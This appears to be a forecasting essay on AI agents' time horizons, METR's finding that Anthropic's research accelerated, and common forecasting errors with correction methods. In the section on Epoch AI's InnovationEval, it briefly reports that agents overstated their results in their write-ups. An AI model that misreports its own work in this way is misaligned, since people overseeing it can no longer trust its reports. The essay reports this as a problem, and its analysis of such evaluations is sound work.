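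OpenAI's published success rates roughly confirm the 12-minute figure. If the two bands are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints), METR's curve can be drawn through each month's success rates.

| Month | Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 1.00 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 0.66 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

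These figures are rough. Each curve passes through only two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks used, so rounding in the published percentages alone could change those horizons by three or four minutes.

Even so, they show how much Naam's conclusion depends on the success rate chosen. The length of task that agents could finish 80% of the time rose only slightly, which fits his claim that OpenAI's workplace horizon lags behind benchmark trends. But the length they could finish 50% of the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR measured on its own tasks.

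### Three objections and a fourth

One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. It combines scores on tests that differ greatly from METR's tasks, and small errors in the conversion grow large for models stronger than any METR has measured. This objection is a good reason to distrust the 26.7 hours and the ratios of 133 and 177. But it can't explain most of the gap, because even the 3.1 hours that METR measured directly in May is about 15 times OpenAI's workplace figure and 20 times Google's.

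Another objection is that some workplace tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in a system it can't access, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but a company's records still include them. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have completed 54% of the possible ones in the shorter band and 41% in the longer. The 80% horizon would then be about 33 minutes instead of 16, which would halve the gap.

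Impossible tasks could explain the gap only if there were far more of them. An 80% horizon of about six hours means that agents finish around 80% of the possible tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band. They finished 35% of all tasks in the band, so about 56% would have to be impossible. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks in this band had involved human intervention, so many of the tasks that agents can't finish alone are possible with a little help.

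Third, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies understate what the best agents can do. Anthropic has published little that would test this. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. This looks much better than OpenAI's rates, but Anthropic's figure covers only coding and comes without an estimate of how long the tasks take people.

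If Anthropic's models are ahead of OpenAI's and Google's, that could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best models from any company with work at OpenAI and Google. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because these compare each company's models with its own work.

Naam's list omits a fourth objection that may matter more. The two sets of human times may describe different people. METR times people who are new to each project, and in its original study, they took 5 to 18 times as long to fix some software issues as the code's maintainers. OpenAI measured difficulty by the time "a human" would need, without specifying whether that person already knew its systems. If its classifier estimated times for experienced staff, a task recorded as 12 minutes might take an outsider between one and four hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to roughly two- to sevenfold.

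The sources also differ in how help is counted. METR's agents have nobody to ask, so they work until they succeed or fail. A researcher at OpenAI may step in to save time or after changing their mind. The task then doesn't count as finished without intervention, even if the agent would have finished it alone.

Naam's ratios are therefore an unreliable measure of how much benchmarks differ from real work. A company could measure this properly by having both insiders and outside professionals do a sample of the tasks its staff delegate.

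### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its records in private. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

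METR estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and the main public evidence for it is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Analysis of growth since October 2025 | Compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
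| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible explanations for the last figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would have the opposite implication. METR also acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

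METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the same figure the AI Futures Project used when it revised its forecasts in November. METR's range implies a speed-up from AI of anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4, so a forecast based only on the central value leaves out most of the uncertainty.

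Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Outsiders can examine the index scores and dispute the 1.9 figure, but they can't check why METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI or how likely the acceleration is to continue.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This left out details in the company's private version, which, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's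 models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low.

METR had some independence from Anthropic. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and it openly criticised the redactions while noting that this could jeopardise its future access. But partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped one planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

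The acceleration surprised many forecasters, including METR's team. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. In this case, Anthropic's statement about itself was a better guide than outsiders' expectations.

Statements based on how productive employees feel deserve less trust. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The clearest example is the 2025 trial, in which programmers thought they were faster when they were slower.

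Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy without any AI assistance if every technical employee could do four hours of work in one hour. Redwood thought this very unlikely. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

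### Agents that try to invent something

METR's finding concerns how fast a company of people and agents makes progress, while Epoch AI tested whether agents could make an advance alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test called InnovationEval, in which an agent tries to discover a training technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent human-written paper. The agent must never have seen the paper. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

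The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a serious problem for a company that wants to rely on agents' reports of their own research.

The 15% result doesn't measure how good the best agent is relative to a human researcher, because Epoch AI chose a technique that had worked well enough to publish, and most ideas researchers try never get that far. A fair comparison would give several people the same problem and budget, and some of them might do no better than the agents. The test also used only one technique. It is decent evidence that agents couldn't reliably invent good training methods in autumn 2026, but weak evidence about how far away that ability is.

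*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another experiment that supports the same conclusion. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have preferred their own approach, but they also knew the questions better than anyone else.

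Agents did somewhat better on Epoch AI's own work tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In February, an Epoch researcher had tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. The two exercises used different tasks and grading, so their results don't establish a trend. A partly finished job may also still take a person hours to fix.

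### How research can speed up without automated inventors

The experiments and the companies' records both show that agents do well when a task has a clear goal and quick feedback, such as watching a training run or building the code for an experiment. They do much worse when they have to decide what is worth trying or whether a result is good. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

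Research at Anthropic could go twice as fast even though agents can't match one published training method. Suppose engineering takes 60% of the time needed to improve a model, and choosing and judging ideas takes the other 40%. If agents make the engineering five times as fast, the total falls to 0.4 + 0.6/5, or 52% of the original time. Progress is then 1.9 times as fast, although people still supply every idea.

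In this example, the speed-up can never exceed 2.5 times (1/0.4), even if the engineering takes no time. OpenAI similarly expects that as agents take over more work, the tasks they do worst will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks. But according to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would clearly stop the acceleration. This disagreement matters most for forecasting 2027, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that could resolve it.

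Google's records show no such change yet. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as not reached. It puts the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at about 30%. Companies define these thresholds differently, so Google's may simply be higher than Anthropic's. A forecast that "AI will double the pace of research by 2027" therefore needs to specify the company, the measure of progress and the baseline period.

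## Recurring errors and how to correct for them

Forecasters who misjudged expert systems, driverless cars and language-model agents often made the same few mistakes. Some make the predicted date too early and others too late, so a forecaster needs to know which ones are present before correcting for them.

### Taking the first step for most of the journey

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research for more than four decades, credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with noticing that AI researchers treated an early success as evidence that they would reach the final goal (*A History of First Step Fallacies*, 2012). This is a mistake in the same way that getting closer to the sky by climbing a hill is no reason to think that more climbing will get you there.

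Researchers usually start with the easiest version of a problem, so an early success shows little about how hard the rest will be. Simon and Newell mistakenly extrapolated from short proofs in logic when they predicted success at chess within ten years. Suppose a prototype car needs help every 10 miles, and a driverless service has to go a million miles between failures. The car needs five tenfold improvements. If each takes two years, the service is ten years away, even though the prototype can already complete a short demonstration ride by itself.

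Dreyfus went further and argued that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI at all. He published this in the same year that a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which began the run of successes that led to today's language models. Judging whether a field is moving quickly or slowly takes a series of dated measurements rather than one success. METR extrapolated from six years of models, so it did not commit the first-step fallacy.

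### The planning fallacy

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote that people estimate how long their own projects will take by imagining the steps and adding them up, and pay little attention to how long similar projects took. Kahneman later called this the inside view, and called looking at similar projects the outside view.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects overrun, retells Kahneman's favourite example. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. The expert couldn't remember one that had finished in under seven years, and about 40% had never finished. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't used them in his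 own estimate.

People leave possible delays out of their forecasts because each one is unlikely. But if a project has 20 possible independent setbacks, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 64%. Very few surprises make a project finish early. Ford's missed promise of a car without a steering wheel by 2021 is a typical case.

The planning fallacy concerns people's own plans, so it applies more to companies than to contest entrants who forecast someone else's model. Companies may also announce dates they know are unrealistic. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) treats honest optimism and deliberate misrepresentation as separate causes of overruns. An outsider usually can't tell which one produced a date, but can correct for both by checking how long similar projects took.

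### Success rates over long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete it 80% of the time, the agent needs to get each step right 99.8% of the time. Demonstrations tend to be too short to show how errors accumulate. AutoGPT's admirers expected it to run a business after watching it do a few steps well.

The calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it repairs four mistakes in five, only 0.2% of steps end in lasting failure, and it completes all 100 steps 82% of the time. Sceptics who compound error rates without allowing for repairs can therefore be far too pessimistic.

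If failure were equally likely in every minute of work, an agent's 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. tdo's figures for GPT-5 give a ratio of 5.5. Task length therefore explains only part of why agents fail, and an agent fails some short tasks nearly every time.

Many readers also treat a 50% horizon as the length of task an agent can do. Aschenbrenner made this mistake easier by predicting a "drop-in remote worker" without giving a success rate. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its work is easy to check. Suppose a task takes a person 40 hours, checking the agent's work takes four, and the person redoes every failure. The expected human time is 4 + 0.5 × 40, or 24 hours, a saving of 40%. If checking takes 20 hours, the agent saves no time.

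METR's logistic curve gives the horizon at any success rate q as h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The table uses GPT-5's slope and an illustrative 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Required success rate | Divide the 50% horizon by | Resulting horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5.5 | 2.9 hours |
| 90% | 15 | 1.1 hours |
| 95% | 37 | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 285 | 3 minutes |

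The last row is little more than a guess. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. But forecasts of agents working unsupervised in a bank or hospital are usually about success rates this high.

### Old baselines and straight lines

If a horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a four-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2.2. AI Digest's contestants faced this problem when they forecast revenue from an outdated figure. Published horizons are often out of date too, because METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some models. Its list, last updated in May 2026, had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

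Even when people start from a current baseline, they tend to add the last period's gain when they should multiply by its growth factor. The best measured horizon rose from 1 hour to 5.3 hours in the nine months to November 2025. Adding that gain again gives 9.7 hours for August 2026, while multiplying by the same growth factor gives 28 hours. The LEAP panel's median forecast for the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was too low in this way.

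### Definitions that move

When a forecast uses a vague term, its author can choose the meaning after seeing the outcome. OpenAI defined its "research intern" in the same announcement that declared the goal met. Critics can do the same by adding conditions the original forecast didn't contain, as Brooks arguably did with remote help for driverless taxis.

A small change of definition can equal many months of progress. Going by the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% time horizons, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% takes about 2.5 doublings, or nine months at the latest pace. How precisely the task is specified can matter even more. In March 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra thought that agents could already do tasks of more than 100 hours, at least three doublings longer, if the specification was extremely precise.

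### Do people overestimate deployment and underestimate benchmarks?

Some of the best-documented results suggest that companies deploy agents later than people predict and that benchmark scores rise faster than people predict, but others contradict this pattern.

| Forecast | Subject | Error | Fits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score for 2022, Steinhardt's contest | Benchmark | Far too low | Yes |
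| Cybench and OSWorld scores for 2025, AI Digest | Benchmark | Too low | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Verified score for 2025, AI Digest | Benchmark | Too high | No |
| Eight-hour horizon by August 2025, Greenblatt's fast scenario | Benchmark | Too high | No |
| Driverless cars, from carmakers and Tesla | Deployment | Too early | Yes |
| AI writing 90% of code by September 2025, Amodei | Deployment | Too early | Yes |
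| AI companies' revenue for 2025, AI Digest | Deployment | Too low | No |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of stops, Brooks | Deployment | Too late | No |

Greenblatt only called the eight-hour scenario plausible, so it is a weaker counterexample than SWE-Bench. Revenue is an imperfect measure of deployment because customers pay for chatbots and for coding agents whose work they check.

A bigger problem with the summary is that different people made the two kinds of forecast. Most of the famous deployment promises came from companies with something to sell, while most of the benchmark forecasts came from contest entrants and survey respondents. The pattern could therefore reflect who was forecasting rather than what they forecast. Comparing forecasts by the same people avoids this problem, and the summary fits those forecasts poorly. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by more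 than they underestimated most benchmarks. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about SWE-Bench and slightly too cautious about revenue, although it also overestimated how much AI would speed up research.

A narrower rule fits better. Forecasters were usually too optimistic when an agent had to work reliably with nobody checking, and too pessimistic when a program could check the answer or a person could easily correct it. This explains why driverless cars came later than forecast and revenue from coding agents came earlier. It doesn't explain SWE-Bench, where a program checks every answer. The best score was already above the middle of the range when the year's forecasts began, and a percentage can't keep growing exponentially as it nears 100. Since the rule is based on results already known, only new forecasts can test it properly.

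### Reference-class forecasting

Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman and Tversky's outside view into a planning method called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, checks how they turned out, and places the new project within that range of outcomes.

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) illustrates the method with subways, using figures that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI prepared for Britain's transport department in 2004. For rail projects, they recommended adding 40% to the promoter's estimate to give a project an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for a four-in-five chance. A £4 billion estimate would become £5.6 billion or £6.3 billion. The method moves the best guess towards the average of past projects and widens the range around it.

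How far to move depends on how well forecasts of this kind have predicted outcomes before. If their correlation with the outcomes is r, the corrected estimate is

average + r × (own estimate − average)

For example, if a team expects a project to take two years, similar projects took six on average, and r is 0.4, the corrected estimate is 6 + 0.4 × (2 − 6), or 4.4 years. The team would keep its own estimate if r were 1 and use the average if r were 0.

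*Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) reports that people forecast much more accurately after answering simple questions that require them to take the outside view. In one experiment, new university students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Students who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores gave estimates that were about a fifth lower, though still too optimistic.

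The choice of reference class can determine a forecast about agents. Someone forecasting an autonomous office worker could use the self-driving promises that Brooks collected, none of which came true on time, or the benchmark forecasts of 2025 and 2026, many of which were too low. Neither is obviously the right comparison. Driverless cars seem closer if mistakes have serious consequences and nobody reviews the work, while the benchmarks seem closer if a program can test the result.

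The method also assumes that future projects will resemble past ones. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* acknowledges that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent. This is rarely a problem for railways, because cost overruns stayed about the same for 70 years, according to Flyvbjerg. The time horizons of AI agents, however, have grown at a changing rate. Models released from 2019 to early 2025 formed a reasonable reference class, but extrapolating from their seven-month doubling time gave only a quarter of the horizon that METR measured in February 2026.

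Recent models may become a poor guide just as quickly. Even forecasts based on models from 2025 will give dates that are too late if the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic continues, while forecasts based only on models from 2026 will give dates that are too early if the acceleration comes from a one-off expansion of training. The best response is to treat the growth rate as uncertain, using recent models for the central estimate and the longer record for the slow end of the range.

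### Why halving every claim would have failed

In 2026, discounting every ambitious claim about AI by the same amount, as many people do to deal with hype, would have made several forecasts worse while barely improving the most exaggerated ones.

| Forecast | Original | Halved | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra: 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | 12 hours | About 12 hours in February |
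| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $45 billion | Over $100 billion in July |
| Todd: FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 16% | 94% in September |
| Musk: share of the US population with access to Tesla robotaxis at the end of 2025 | 50% | 25% | A handful of cities by July 2026 |

A model matched half of Cotra's forecast within three weeks, while half of Musk's was still far too high. No single factor could have corrected both, because Cotra extended a measured trend and Musk assumed that a company would solve self-driving, get permission and build a fleet within months.

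Discounting the speed of progress leads to even larger forecasting errors. Someone who doubled Cotra's waiting time would have expected a 24-hour horizon in December 2027. If the horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be above 400 hours by then.

### A correction procedure

A forecaster can correct for each error separately, in this order:

1. Fix the criterion. State the kind of task, how long it takes a person and how well that person knows the project. Then state the success rate, the amount of human help allowed and who will judge the result.
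2. Find the latest measured value, along with its date and its interval. If the best models have outgrown the test, treat the last reliable value as a minimum.
3. Convert that value to the success rate that the criterion requires.
4. Adjust for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work, using workplace records if there are any.
5. Divide the target length by the adjusted horizon, take the logarithm to base 2 to get the number of doublings, and multiply by the doubling time.
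6. Widen the range to cover errors in every input, including the doubling time.
7. Name the evidence that would change the forecast, and say by how much.

Measured values are often hard to find. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged the model roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic. It also thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A forecaster could use these judgments as a rough check but not as a starting value.

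The ratio used to convert between success rates is also uncertain, since it was nearly twice as high for Claude Opus 4.6 as for GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian found that curves with one slope for all models predicted better than METR's curves, which have a separately fitted slope for each model, on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. This suggests that much of the variation between models is noise, and that forecasters should use one ratio for all of them.

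Forecasters can easily count the same difference twice when adjusting for the workplace. Part of the measured gap probably comes from comparing newcomers' times with experienced staff's, so a forecaster who has already accounted for this difference in the criterion should use a smaller adjustment.

For a task outside software, the forecaster should look for time horizons and doubling times from that task's field. METR has estimated them for self-driving and computer use, though from less robust data than it has for software.

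### A worked example: a week of unaided work

A prediction of when agents will complete 40-hour software tasks without help 80% of the time could be tested on 100 tasks drawn at random from several companies' lists of planned work, each of which would take a skilled developer new to the project about 40 hours. The milestone is reached when at least one agent on public sale completes at least 80 of them. The agent gets no help after the instructions, and reviewers who don't know who did the work decide whether to accept it.

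The inputs here are illustrative. The starting horizon is 16 hours at 50% success, the longest that METR considered reliable on its older tasks. Dividing by 5.5 gives a horizon of 2.9 hours at 80% success. Reaching 40 hours from there takes log₂(40/2.9), or 3.8, doublings. If agents can handle only a tenth of the 2.9 hours in real work, the starting horizon falls to 17 minutes and the number of doublings needed rises to 7.1.

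The starting value of a working week, which Faisal relays, is more recent but less certain because most of the human times in METR's new suite are estimates. The table shows the results for both starting values.

| 50% horizon now | Workplace gap | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 hours | None | 3.8 | 14 months | 26 months |
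| 16 hours | Tenfold | 7.1 | 26 months | 50 months |
| 40 hours | None | 2.5 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 40 hours | Tenfold | 5.8 | 21 months | 40 months |

OpenAI's workplace records show an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to the 17 minutes in the second row. Starting directly from 16 minutes gives 7.2 doublings, or 26 to 51 months. From a 40-hour benchmark horizon, a tenfold gap would put the workplace horizon at 44 minutes, which is too high for OpenAI. Matching OpenAI's figure would require a gap of about 27-fold. The second row is therefore a better guide to work like OpenAI's than the fourth, even though it starts from an older benchmark figure.

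The next table starts from the 26-month estimate in the second row and changes one assumption at a time. The factor of 2.3 is the possible error in METR's horizons that ErnestScribbler calculated, and the 33-fold gap is Naam's ratio for OpenAI.

| Assumption changed | Shorter wait | Longer wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True starting horizon is 2.3 times higher or lower | 21 months | 30 months |
| 50% horizon is 3.1 or 10 times the 80% horizon | 23 months | 29 months |
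| No workplace gap, or a 33-fold gap | 14 months | 32 months |
| Doubling time of 2.9 or 7 months | 21 months | 50 months |

The predicted date depends most on the doubling time, followed by the workplace gap. Whether the best model's horizon is 16 hours or 37 changes the date by only about four months, though that question gets far more attention.

Several inputs could be wrong at once, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The uncertainty is roughly 1.2 doublings for the starting horizon, 0.9 for the conversion and 2.5 for the workplace gap. If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.9 doublings, which puts the total between 4.2 and 10 doublings. The lower figure takes 15 months at 3.6 months per doubling, and the higher one takes 70 months at seven months per doubling. A forecaster with no further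 evidence should therefore give a range of roughly one to six years, with a central estimate of two to three.

Even this range depends on the workplace horizon growing about as fast as the benchmark horizon. OpenAI's 80% horizon seems to have risen only slightly between March and October, although the figures are too rough to rule out a doubling. If reliability in real work is improving much more slowly than benchmark scores, every date in the example is too early.

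OpenAI's next figures could help settle this. EconoTimes reports a 46% success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026. If the workplace horizon doubles every 3.6 months from the 17 minutes in the example, that rate should rise to around 80% within a year. With a doubling time of seven months, it should rise to around 60%. A rate still near 50% would be a good reason to move the forecast back by years, unless OpenAI's researchers had started delegating harder tasks.

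Progress on judgment would be a reason to move the forecast date earlier, because real 40-hour tasks usually involve decisions that no program can check. Faisal reports that on METR's test of designing AI evaluations, every model was "clearly below the bar" a year ago, while Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". METR has only a few such tasks, so one borderline result should change the forecast very little. If several models comfortably passed a larger set, forecasters could reasonably assume a much smaller workplace gap. Removing a tenfold gap entirely would make the date a year earlier at the current doubling time.
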